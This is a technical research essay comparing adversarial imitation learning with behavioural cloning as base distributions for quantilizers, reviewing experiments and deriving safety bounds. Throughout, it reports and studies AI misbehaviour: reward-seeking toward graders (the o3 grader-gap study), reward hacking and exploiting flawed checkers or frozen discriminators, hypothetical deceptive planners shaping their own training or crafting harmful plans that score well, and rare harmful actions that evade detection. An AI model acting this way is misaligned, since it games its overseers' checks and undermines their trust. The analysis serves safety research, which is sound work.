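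The two methods also update on different actions. Cloning raises the probability of the action the human took, whether or not the network would have chosen it. A policy-gradient method, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for imitators, adjusts the probabilities of actions the imitator tried, according to whether they scored better or worse than expected. If the imitator never tries an action, training provides no direct evidence about it. A deceptive planner inside an adversarial imitator would therefore have more influence over its own training than one inside a clone. An entropy bonus reduces that influence by making the imitator try more actions, but it can't guarantee that the imitator tries the rare ones that matter.

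### Planning inside trained networks

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, nobody had found a clear example of a network that had learned to search for plans on its own. The best-studied candidate since then plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push may make a level impossible. The network has a memory and runs several rounds of computation before each move, but its designers trained it with model-free reinforcement learning and gave it no planning procedure.

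In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan inside the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that training encourages the network to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a course of action.

An agent could play well using only a large collection of habits, so Bush, Chung, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal state whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. After training on 3,000 episodes, these classifiers predicted far better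 on new levels than similar classifiers that saw only the board. On some levels, the internal state first represented a shorter route for a box that would have failed, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent by altering its plan. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to play better with extra thinking time.

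Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network keeps separate maps of the board for different directions of movement, and high values on a map mark the squares where a box or the player will move that way. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so another path can take its place.

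To test whether the maps hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the network had stored in them from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 maps they had identified as holding paths reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while erasing the 37 other maps reduced it by 10.5 percent. To compare equal numbers of maps, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path maps, which still reduced the rate by 41.3 percent. Changing the values in the movement maps made the network take a different action chosen by the researchers 88 percent of the time. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately.

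The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer and argue that the values on its maps act as an internal measure of how good each move is. This measure differs from the training reward, which included a small penalty for every step, because the maps don't record path length. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths only because it extends paths a few squares at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer path. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that training can produce a planner whose objective differs slightly from the one it was trained on.

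Whether this meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how explicitly a network must represent its objective. The values on the maps resemble a score for each move, but they don't form a separate function that the network applies to finished plans. For an imitator, meeting the definition matters less than the evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce detailed planning that nobody programmed.

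Reinforcement learning isn't the only kind of training that can produce planning. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network in 2024, and in 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. Neither system was trained purely by cloning people, since the chess network learned to predict a search program's choices and Claude had further training after it learned to predict text. But both learned largely by prediction, so replacing adversarial imitation with cloning probably wouldn't stop an imitator from learning to plan. Cohen's expectation that good imitators of humans will plan seems reasonable for both methods.

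### Whether models learn to aim at their grader

If an imitator contains a planner, the planner's objective could be the learned reward itself. The imitator would then choose actions that the discriminator rewards, instead of acting as the human would for the human's reasons. It might behave identically to an imitator that acts for the human's reasons while the discriminator is accurate and in use.

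Researchers call this reward-seeking when it occurs in language models. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, earning high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. The boat-racing program that circled to collect boosts was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a process that assigns reward. A small network that GAIL trains to control a simulated robot probably lacks that concept too. A large language model's training data includes text about graders and discriminators, so the model could reason about its own.

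Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure this. In a simple example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. Because models may treat such claims in a prompt as suspect, the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented articles and textbooks.

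They trained two copies of each model. One read documents in which the grader prefers a certain coding style while the developer prefers the opposite, and the other read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking, which they call the grader gap, is

rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the developer prefers it.

If the first copy used the style 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. Setting the grader against another authority matters because, if the documents described only the grader's taste, a model might adopt the style on the assumption that users liked it too.

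Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task, so it could either keep the promise or finish the work.

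To check the measure, they tried it on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. On one coding style, the gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points to 86 after that training. The gap rose far less for Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This doesn't refute the o3 result, because OpenAI's training run and Olmo's differ in many ways, but it does mean that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to predict reward-seeking.

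The variety of the training may matter. The forum post *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model in which each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or task-specific skills. Whichever approach gets more reward becomes more common, and each improves with use. In a single environment, reasoning about reward dominates if it starts out more effective or improves fast enough to catch up. With many environments, what a model learns in one also helps it in others. If reasoning about reward has an average advantage and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills, enough variety makes it dominate even if it starts out very rare.

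The post's author warns against taking the details seriously. In the model, for instance, improvement in one approach never helps the other. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives the subject a firmer basis with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its authors tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

Applied to imitators, the toy model suggests little reward-seeking in a network that learns to walk like one recorded robot, and more in a language model that learns to imitate people across thousands of kinds of conversation. This is because the language model faces the same discriminator in all of them, so working out what it accepts as human would be useful in each. Arthur, in Christiano's game, is a reward-seeker by design, but unlike GAIL's imitator he cares only about the current round.

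None of these studies tested an adversarial imitator. The Sokoban networks learned from a reward for solving puzzles, and o3 learned from graders in a run meant to increase its capabilities. But Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to a language model trained against a discriminator to imitate people. One copy would be given text stating that people usually end their messages with a greeting but that the discriminator scores messages without one higher. The other copy would be given the reverse. An imitator that had only learned to act like people should follow the information about people, and one that aims at its learned reward should follow the information about the discriminator.

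## How adversarial and cloned imitators compare in experiments

The three views lead to different predictions about measurable behavior. If the inner loop only fits the human distribution, an adversarial imitator should act at least as much like its demonstrator as a clone does. If the learned reward leaves a tilt, the imitator should differ from the demonstrator in ways that score higher under that reward. An imitator with its own objective could match the demonstrator throughout a test, so these experiments are mainly evidence about the first two views.

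### GAIL's control tasks

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a humanoid robot. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true score, which the imitators never saw. Each demonstration supplied about 50 pairs of situation and action. The table gives average scores on four tasks, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

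| Task (demonstrations) | Cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (4) | 51 ± 1 | 3,614 ± 7 | 3,571 ± 184 |
| Walker (25) | 1,599 ± 1,457 | 6,832 ± 255 | 6,717 ± 846 |
| Humanoid (240) | 5,661 ± 3,601 | 10,362 ± 61 | 9,575 ± 1,751 |
| Reacher (18) | −4.8 ± 2.3 | −8.3 ± 22.0 | −4.1 ± 1.7 |

On the walking and hopping robots, GAIL did far better. The Hopper clone scored little more than a random policy, which gets about 14. The figures for these robots seem to come from one trained policy per setting, and clones evidently varied a lot, since the Walker clone scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations and only 1,599 with 25. GAIL also benefited from 25 million simulated practice steps on Hopper and Walker and 75 million on Humanoid, while cloning had none. On Reacher, where an arm reaches for a target, cloning did better, by a wide margin with only four demonstrations (−11 against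 GAIL's −67).

Task scores don't show whether an imitator copied its demonstrator faithfully or improved on it. A perfect copy of the Humanoid demonstrator would average about 9,575, with a standard deviation of about 1,751. GAIL's imitator averaged 8 percent more, with a standard deviation of only 61, so it had lost most of the demonstrator's bad runs. The short demonstrations may have contained few of them, or GAIL's always-positive reward may have favored staying upright. Either way, the imitator's runs weren't a fair sample of the demonstrator's. This change looks welcome, but the same score could hide harmful changes, such as a robot swinging its arms at bystanders to run faster.

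*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports a clearer case, in a simplified version of the video game Asterix. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, GAIL scored 1.44 with one standard method of restraining the discriminator and 0.22 with another. Some of the excess over the demonstrator's score may come from the data, because the researchers collected only successful demonstrations. But with the same game and the same kind of demonstrator, changing how the discriminator was restrained produced very different imitators.

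### Human demonstrators

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues tested whether such results hold when the demonstrators are people. They trained more than 500,000 agents in eight simulated environments, varying more than 50 design choices, such as the reward function and the size of the discriminator. For two of the environments, in which a five-fingered robot hand opens a door or hammers a nail, they had demonstrations from both humans and a reinforcement-learning agent, so they could change the demonstrator and keep the task the same.

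The best design depended on the demonstrator. AIRL's reward worked best with artificial demonstrators, and GAIL's worked best with human ones. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger measures against overfitting also worked better with human data. Orsini and colleagues concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, though they warned against drawing general conclusions from two environments.

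Orsini and colleagues offer some reasons for the difference. A person may pause to think, so the most common recorded action in some situations is to do nothing. People also decided when the task was finished, while the imitator always had to act for exactly 200 steps, so it may have had no way to match them exactly. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward puts an unlimited penalty on going anywhere the human never goes, while GAIL's penalty has a ceiling. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the ceiling helps when an exact match is impossible. For a base distribution, this has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the reward that worked best with human data also penalizes behavior no human showed less heavily.

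The experiments again measured success by the environment's score, which didn't quite match what the people were trying to achieve. The door task gives the highest score for a fully open door, and people sometimes stopped slightly before that, so an imitator that opened it fully would score higher by being less like them. Imitators of humans also scored better when the discriminator received only the situations they reached and not their actions. Leaving out the actions is reasonable if the goal is to open the door, but it removes any direct check on whether the imitator chooses the actions a person would.

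The study by Orsini and colleagues mostly compares versions of adversarial imitation with each other, so it doesn't show whether adversarial imitators are closer to people than clones are. One relevant result is that when they started adversarial training from a clone, the policy usually got worse at first, because a randomly initialized discriminator and value estimate were guiding it. By the end of training, starting from a clone had made little difference in most environments.

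### Retraining on a saved reward

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) repeats the common claim that AIRL learns rewards that carry over to changed environments. Fu and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, the demonstrator went around a wall in a simulated maze to reach a target, and the researchers then moved the opening to the other side. In the second, a four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests, they used the reward AIRL had already learned to train a new policy in the changed environment.

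In the new maze, the policy trained on AIRL's reward scored −8.8, almost matching the −8.5 of an agent trained on the true reward. GAIL's old policy, used without retraining, scored −29.9. With the disabled robot, the policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130, compared with 316 for the true reward and −59 for GAIL's old policy. AIRL's reward worked only when it depended on the situation alone. When it could also depend on the action, the new policies scored −31 in the maze and −41 with the disabled robot.

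So a saved reward can encode an outcome, and a new policy can pursue that outcome by means nobody demonstrated. This doesn't prove that the method turns imitation into optimization, because people also pursue outcomes by new means. A commuter whose usual road is closed takes another one, and an imitator that kept driving at the barrier would be imitating that commuter badly. A fair test would compare the new policy with a human who faces the same change.

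Fu and colleagues' demonstrator was a reinforcement learner rather than a person, so retraining it on the true reward is a reasonable guide to what it would do in the new maze. It is less clear that retraining would predict what a person would do. Someone with two injured limbs might hobble on or might sit down and call for help, but a reward for forward movement would train only the hobbling. A useful experiment would put people and retrained policies in the same altered environment and compare how they act, as well as whether they reach the goal.

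Saving the reward is also a separate decision from using AIRL to imitate. In the large study by Orsini and colleagues, AIRL's shaping term made little difference to imitation, and using the policy's own probabilities in the discriminator, as AIRL does, made imitation worse, mainly with one reinforcement-learning algorithm. They point out that both features were meant to recover a transferable reward.

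### Cloning over long tasks

The usual explanation for GAIL's lead is that a clone's errors compound as a task gets longer. If this flaw is inherent in cloning, designers of quantilizers may have to accept an inner loop for long tasks, but Foster and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that it is.

Their central idea is to count errors by the episode instead of by the step. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a fixed list of candidate policies that includes the expert's. Any candidate that contradicts a demonstration is out. A candidate that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction p of episodes survives n demonstrations with probability (1−p)ⁿ. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that every survivor departs from the expert in at most

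log(1,000,000/0.05)/1,000 ≈ 1.7 percent

of episodes. The length of an episode doesn't appear in this calculation. A longer episode gives a bad policy more chances to go wrong, but it gives the demonstrations equally many chances to expose it.

The calculation changes if the policy can differ at every step. With a million candidates for each of 100 steps, there are a million to the power of 100 combinations, and the same 1,000 demonstrations guarantee nothing. It also changes if the expert's actions vary, because one unexpected action no longer rules out a candidate. For such experts the squared growth can return, although Foster and colleagues proved that, under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes with little loss, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the task's length.

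They also tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and the video game BeamRider, using demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning. As the tasks got longer, the reward gap between the clone and the demonstrator, as a fraction of the total reward available, didn't grow on the robot task and shrank slightly in the game. In simplified language-generation experiments, length had little effect overall, but the results were less consistent.

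None of this contradicts GAIL's results. Foster and colleagues showed that long tasks need not make cloning harder, but clones can still fail when they have only four demonstrations. Their theorem also assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy and that training finds the best fit, which may not hold in practice. The clones that Park and Levine trained on unlimited demonstrations still failed at some manipulation tasks, and compounding error may not be the reason.

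Foster and colleagues also compared cloning with "online" imitation, meaning methods such as DAgger that keep consulting the expert. They proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, these methods need not beat cloning. GAIL practices without consulting the expert, so the theorem doesn't directly show how much practice helps. The robot experiments suggest that it helps a great deal when demonstrations are scarce. When demonstrations are plentiful, as they are for human text, an inner loop needs some other justification.

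### Language models that imitate a stronger model

Language models make it easier to compare behavior as well as scores. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, students learned from about 200,000 responses by GPT-5-Chat, either by cloning alone or by cloning followed by adversarial training. The discriminator saw the full prompt and response. GPT-4o then judged the students' answers to 500 new prompts. The results for the largest student, a model with 14 billion parameters, were:

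| Model | Judge's score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat (the teacher) | 51.7 | 329 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| Cloned student | 50.6 | 319 |
| Adversarial student | 52.1 | 439 |

The adversarial student scored higher than the clone and slightly higher than the teacher. People also usually preferred the adversarial students' responses. But the clone's responses were closer to the teacher's in length and shared more short word sequences with them. The researchers interpret this as cloning memorizing local wording while adversarial training captures overall style. That may be right, but a response a third longer than the teacher's is still a systematic departure from the teacher. Longer answers may also have raised the judge's scores. The researchers chose which version of each student to report partly by those scores, after excluding versions whose responses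 were too long or short.

The lead over cloning also depends on the judge. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* repeated the comparison with two students and three judges, and the adversarial student's average lead ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points. In one run, the discriminator could still tell the teacher's response from the student's 89 percent of the time, on average. Perfect imitation would have reduced this to 50 percent. A model with 7 billion parameters probably can't match GPT-5-Chat, so it has to differ from its teacher in some way, as Christiano's slow robot had to differ from the human.

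In a toy experiment in the distillation paper, the teacher picked among ten options and favored several separate clusters of them, while the student could represent only a distribution with a single peak. The student trained by cloning spread its choices across all the options, and the student trained adversarially concentrated on a region it could match. In driving, a clone with the same limitation that has seen people pass an obstacle on both the left and the right will sometimes drive straight at it. An adversarial imitator may pass on the left every time, which is dangerous if the left side is unsafe.

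The researchers also tried freezing the discriminator. After about 300 training steps, the student was exploiting it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. They saw no such collapse over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. This is good evidence that continued updating prevents the worst tilts, but the lengths in the table suggest that it doesn't prevent all of them.

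### Language models that imitate human work

A discriminator that is given only part of a model's output doesn't constrain the rest. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes a method in which a critic is given an expert's answer and the model's, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic doesn't compare the reasoning behind the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematical tasks and, for poems, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

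| Task | Cloning | Adversarial training | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath (general mathematics) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 5.9 | 25.0 | not applicable |

The adversarial model did much better than the clone, and on Countdown it also learned to try combinations and backtrack when a total was too high, which the clone did not. When Cai and colleagues let it write more, its accuracy rose from 33 percent at 256 tokens to 61 percent at 4,096, while the clone stayed at about 41 percent. The clone had been trained on answers without reasoning, so this partly compares a model that works through a problem with one that doesn't. The adversarial model was also trained to produce human-like outputs but left to find its own way of producing them.

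An imitator that wrote as well as the poets would win about half of its comparisons, so the poetry result is a move toward human quality. It is little evidence about the range of poems, because a model that wrote the same good sonnet for every prompt that allowed one could also win half the time. The main results don't measure diversity or the probability the model assigns to human poems it hasn't seen. The distillation experiments don't report that probability either. It would be informative because an imitator that gives no probability to something people do gets the worst possible score if the test includes it, however good its own outputs are.

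Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested human-likeness more directly in *Right in the Right Way*, using bug fixes and stories written by people. Their main method multiplies the discriminator's score by a reward for succeeding at the task, but they also trained models on the discriminator's score alone. That version is the closest of these experiments to the case at issue, since it has human demonstrators, an inner loop and no other reward.

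For bug fixes, Damani and colleagues measured how much of a program each fix changed, because people usually change little. Models trained only to pass the tests rewrote whole programs, despite an instruction not to. Like the clone, the discriminator-only model made small changes and didn't become much better at fixing bugs. It started from an ordinary chat model, not a clone, so its small edits can't be left over from cloning. Here the inner loop seems to have taught a human habit without making the model optimize for success. They reason that if the discriminator had been able to identify correct fixes, its score would have worked as a test of correctness, and accuracy would have risen.

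GPT-5.5 labeled 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and the researchers compared the proportions with those in human stories. Training on a judge's preferences alone made stories less varied and less like human ones. The discriminator-only model stayed close to the human proportions but won few comparisons against human stories. The combined method raised the win rate from 2 to 22 percent while keeping much more of the variety. All of these models started from a clone, which may explain some of the discriminator-only model's similarity to human writing.

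Damani and colleagues gave their discriminators a short description of each story instead of the raw text, and for bug fixes they gave them the code without the reasoning. They worried that a discriminator with access to everything would rely on superficial differences such as formatting. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) goes further and restricts the discriminator to a list of named properties of a response, so that people can inspect what it rewards, but acknowledges that this doesn't stop a model from over-optimizing the reward. Both designs make the learned reward easier to control but leave everything outside the chosen features unconstrained.

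The discriminator can also limit how much another optimizer exploits a flawed reward. Damani and colleagues tested this on number puzzles with a deliberately flawed checker. A model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the flaw. When they added a discriminator trained on demonstrations, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, with little exploitation. These exploits are easy to tell from genuine solutions, and the discriminator might have missed a subtler one.

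### Rare behavior

These experiments measure what imitators usually do, so they can miss rare behavior. Ho and Ermon's figures for the larger robots come from 50 runs of each policy, and 50 runs without a disaster show only that the disaster rate is probably below 6 percent. Similarly, if one story in a thousand had some alarming feature, a sample of 200 stories would have an 82 percent chance of including none of them.

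Averages hide rare events even in larger samples. If a robot scores zero on one run in a million and 10,000 on every other run, its average is 9,999.99. If the failure becomes a thousand times as common, the average falls only to 9,990. Measures of distance between the imitator's behavior and the human's have a similar weakness, because they weight each difference by how often it occurs.

The probability that an imitator assigns to human actions is a better measure for some purposes, but while it falls sharply if the imitator leaves out something people do, it hardly changes if the imitator adds something they don't. Moving 0.1 percent of the probability to a new and harmful action lowers the average log-probability of the human's actions by only about 0.001. Cloning maximizes this average log-probability, so a clone can also carry a small amount of harmful behavior with almost no effect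 on its training score.

Another difficulty with adversarial training is that the discriminator learns from samples. *Persistent Negatives* warns that a failure missing from the student's latest responses can drop out of the discriminator's training, even though the student could still produce it. To counter this, the paper keeps a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, which covers about 16 training steps. The pool helps with failures that were common a few steps ago, but a failure that occurs once in a million responses has only about a 0.4 percent chance of being in it.

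To study rare behavior directly, researchers could have demonstrators perform a harmless, recognizable action at random in 1 percent of episodes, train a clone and an adversarial imitator on 10,000 demonstrations, and run each for 10,000 episodes. An accurate imitator would perform the action about 100 times, give or take roughly 15, so a rate twice or half the demonstrators' rate would be easy to see. Repeating the experiment with rarer actions would show what each method does when the demonstrations contain only one or two examples, or none.

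## What the quantilizer's bound needs from the imitator

A small difference between the imitator and the human does little harm in most uses of imitation, but it can become a large one in a quantilizer, which picks from the imitator's highest-scoring behavior. The quantilizer's basic bound is relative to the imitator, so a designer who has only the human's safety record also needs to know how the imitator compares with the human.

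### Two bounds for a learned base distribution

The human takes action a with probability h(a), the imitator with probability p(a), and the quantilizer with probability Q(a). The basic bound comes from Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q, so a bound in terms of the human requires some link between p and h.

One possible link is a limit on their ratio. Suppose the imitator never makes an action more than K times as likely as the human does, so that p(a) ≤ K·h(a). Then Q(a) ≤ K·h(a)/q, and multiplying by the cost and summing gives

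Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (K/q) Σ h(a)c(a).

With q = 0.01 and K = 2, a human disaster rate of one in a million means the quantilizer's rate is at most one in 5,000. The ratio between the imitator's and the human's probabilities matters only for harmful actions, so exaggerating a harmless habit doesn't weaken the bound. But if the imitator ever takes a harmful action that the human never takes, no finite K is large enough.

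The other link is total variation distance, e = ½ Σ |p(a) − h(a)|. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the human and the imitator give to any set of actions. If no action costs more than C, the worst an imitator can do is to move probability e from free actions to actions that cost C. Its expected cost is then at most eC above the human's, and so

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (Σ h(a)c(a) + eC)/q.

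This bound allows for actions that no human takes, but it needs a limit on how bad an action can be. The term eC/q also stays the same however careful the human is.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a reason to care about ratios of probabilities. People tolerate bad events that happen one time in ten, but they keep devastating ones far rarer. A rise in an event's probability from 1 percent to 2 percent should therefore worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1 percent. Total variation treats these two changes almost identically, but the ratio is 2 for the first and ten million for the second.

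### A dangerous imitator that is hard to detect

Let a disaster cost 1 and everything else cost 0. With q = 0.01 and a human disaster rate of one in a million, a perfect imitator gives the quantilizer a disaster rate of at most 0.0001. If the imitator differs from the human by e = 0.005, the limit becomes

(0.000001 + 0.005)/0.01 ≈ 0.5.

An imitator reaches this limit if the whole excess of 0.005 consists of disasters and the utility function U ranks them all in the top hundredth. About half of the quantilizer's choices are then disasters.

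Even the best possible discriminator could barely tell this imitator from the human. Given equal numbers of samples from each, it would be right with probability ½ + e/2, or 50.25 percent of the time. The standard error of its measured accuracy after n guesses is about 0.5/√n, so its edge of 0.25 percentage points over chance would equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 160,000 guesses.

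Someone who can recognize a disaster on sight needs far fewer samples. This imitator causes a disaster about once in 200 attempts, so 600 attempts would very probably reveal at least one. The larger number applies when the harm isn't visible in the action, as with a damaging clause in a long contract or a flaw in a program that causes trouble a year later. To keep the added term within the original limit of 0.0001, e would have to be at most one in a million. Detecting a difference of that size from accuracy alone would take about four trillion guesses.

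Different measures of distance give very different impressions of the same imitator:

| Measure | Value for this imitator |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL reduces | 0.0025 bits (maximum 1) |
| Σ h log(h/p), which cloning reduces | 0.005 nats |
| Σ p log(p/h), the same measure with the roles reversed | 0.038 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence, Σ (p−h)²/h | 25 |
| Largest ratio, K | about 5,000 |

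Neither GAIL nor cloning could improve its objective much by removing the disasters. The last two measures would reveal the problem, but calculating them requires the human's probabilities for rare actions. Engineers have only samples of what the human did, and those samples probably contain no disasters.

### Whether the errors rank highly

The figure of one half is a worst case because it requires the imitator's errors to be disasters that all rank in the top hundredth under U. If these excess disasters all rank lower, the quantilizer never chooses them. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, it chooses them 0.5 percent of the time, as often as the imitator does.

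A gradual tilt can also be much less dangerous than its total variation suggests. Suppose the scores of the human's plans under U follow a bell curve, and only the top one in a million plans are disastrous, because they exploit a flaw in U. If the learned reward shifts the imitator's scores upward by a tenth of a standard deviation, the total variation is about 0.04, eight times as large as before, and the bound based on it is useless because it exceeds 1. Yet disasters become only 1.6 times as likely, and the quantilizer's disaster rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.00016. A shift of a full standard deviation makes disasters 87 times as likely, and the quantilizer then causes a disaster in about one of every 115 attempts.

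Errors are most likely to rank highly when the learned reward and U have the same flaws. This is clearest when an engineer infers a reward by IRL, trains the imitator on it and then reuses it as U. If that reward overvalues speed, the training may make reckless plans more common, and ranking by U then puts them at the top.

The discriminator and the utility function can also overlap in less obvious ways. If both are built on the same language model, both may favor long answers, or both may examine a program's output and ignore its code. Damani and colleagues' combined method already rewards success at the task during training. A quantilizer that ranked the trained model's outputs by the same reward would select for it a second time, and the factor 1/q limits only that second selection.

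Engineers can reduce the overlap by building U from different data and measurements. A learned reward may also err in the opposite direction from U, which would make high-scoring disasters rarer in the base distribution. An ordinary clone's errors seem less likely to coincide with U's, because the clone has no learned reward to push them toward high scores. They can still coincide if the clone generalizes badly in the same situations where U is wrong.

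### Matching steps without matching plans

An imitator can match the human's occupancy measure without matching whole plans, and the mismatch can be severe for a quantilizer that selects whole plans. Suppose an installer wires both ends of a cable to standard X half the time (XX) and both ends to standard Y the other half (YY). An imitator that has no record of the first end when it reaches the second can match the installer at each end by choosing X or Y with equal probability. It then produces XX, XY, YX and YY a quarter of the time each, so half its cables are mixed, although the installer never made a mixed cable.

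The two occupancy measures are identical, but the total variation between the plans is one half, and the ratio K is infinite because the installer never makes mixed cables. If U favors mixed cables, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 or lower makes only mixed cables. The problem gets worse in longer tasks, and with ten linked choices instead of two, 99.8 percent of the imitator's plans would be mixed.

A memoryless clone fails in the same way. The recorded pairs of situation and action show X and Y equally often at each end, so a 50/50 choice at each end fits them best. The failure comes from the missing memory, so replacing the inner loop with cloning wouldn't help. Including the history in the situation does help, because an imitator that sees its earlier choice can learn that the installer always wires the second end to X after wiring the first to X. A language model already receives this history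 as the preceding text. But histories vary far more than single situations, so each one has fewer demonstrations.

Matching occupancy measures is enough when costs add up step by step, as fuel use does. For such tasks, there is a form of quantilization that maximizes

expected reward − η · max over s of [ρ_π(s)/ρ_human(s)],

where ρ(s) is how often a policy visits situation s and η sets the strength of the penalty. Any cost that depends only on the situations visited can grow by at most the largest of these ratios. This version needs an imitator with the right visit frequencies, which is what GAIL aims for. The cost of a miswired cable doesn't add up in this way, since neither end is wrong by itself.

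Visit frequencies can still be better to control than action probabilities. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested both as ways to keep a system close to a trusted policy while it optimized a flawed reward. Limiting the change in visit frequencies consistently worked better. In a simulation of glucose monitoring, policies with similar action probabilities produced vastly different glucose levels in patients, because small differences in each action accumulated.

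### Handing the task to a maximizer

An agent that only looks for a good enough plan might decide to build a maximizer, since a maximizer would probably achieve a good enough result. In its announcement of Taylor's paper, MIRI explains that a quantilizer can avoid this because maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to sample from the top of a base distribution. If the human would hand the task to an unrestricted maximizer once in ten million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000.

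This protection depends on the act being rare in the base distribution. An imitator preserves it by planning as the human does and handing over control as rarely, because the bound doesn't depend on what happens inside the imitator. But if the imitator contains a planner with its own objective, the quantilizer chooses among plans produced by that planner. The user is then safe only to the extent that the planner produces plans with the same frequencies as the human.

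Suppose one plan in 10,000 serves the planner's objective in a harmful way. A 0.01-quantilizer could then carry out such plans up to 1 percent of the time. Ordinary errors would reach this limit only if they happened to rank highly, but a planner that can predict how U scores plans could design its harmful ones to score well. Evidence that the imitator's errors are usually harmless would then offer little reassurance, because the planner's own search would produce the worst case.

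### Trouble with a purely predictive base

Cloning doesn't remove the danger of selecting from a learned distribution. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learners that must stay close to a base policy trained only to predict, with no inner loop. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence, Σ π log(π/p), where π is the new policy and p is the base policy. A q-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most log(1/q) from its base distribution, or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01, so the paper's results are also relevant to quantilizers.

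Their theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the human and gives simpler ones more initial weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts that the human will pursue the utility function almost perfectly, so no past data can separate the two. If the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the second hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first. A reinforcement learner can wait for the event and then adopt this unlikely behavior, with only a limited increase in its KL divergence from the imitator.

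Michael Cohen earlier replied to Krueger that ordinary data soon make superhuman hypotheses improbable. That reply doesn't apply to hypotheses that predict ordinary behavior until something new happens. More data help very little, because they rule out only the hypotheses that switch at events that have already occurred. The result is still compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation by itself is probably safe, because direct samples from the imitator would rarely show the switch. The danger comes from an optimizer that searches for it.

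In the experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral served as the base policy and also wrote the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. It used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model gave more silence a higher probability. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model the better teacher in about 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 percent with the 20-nat agents.

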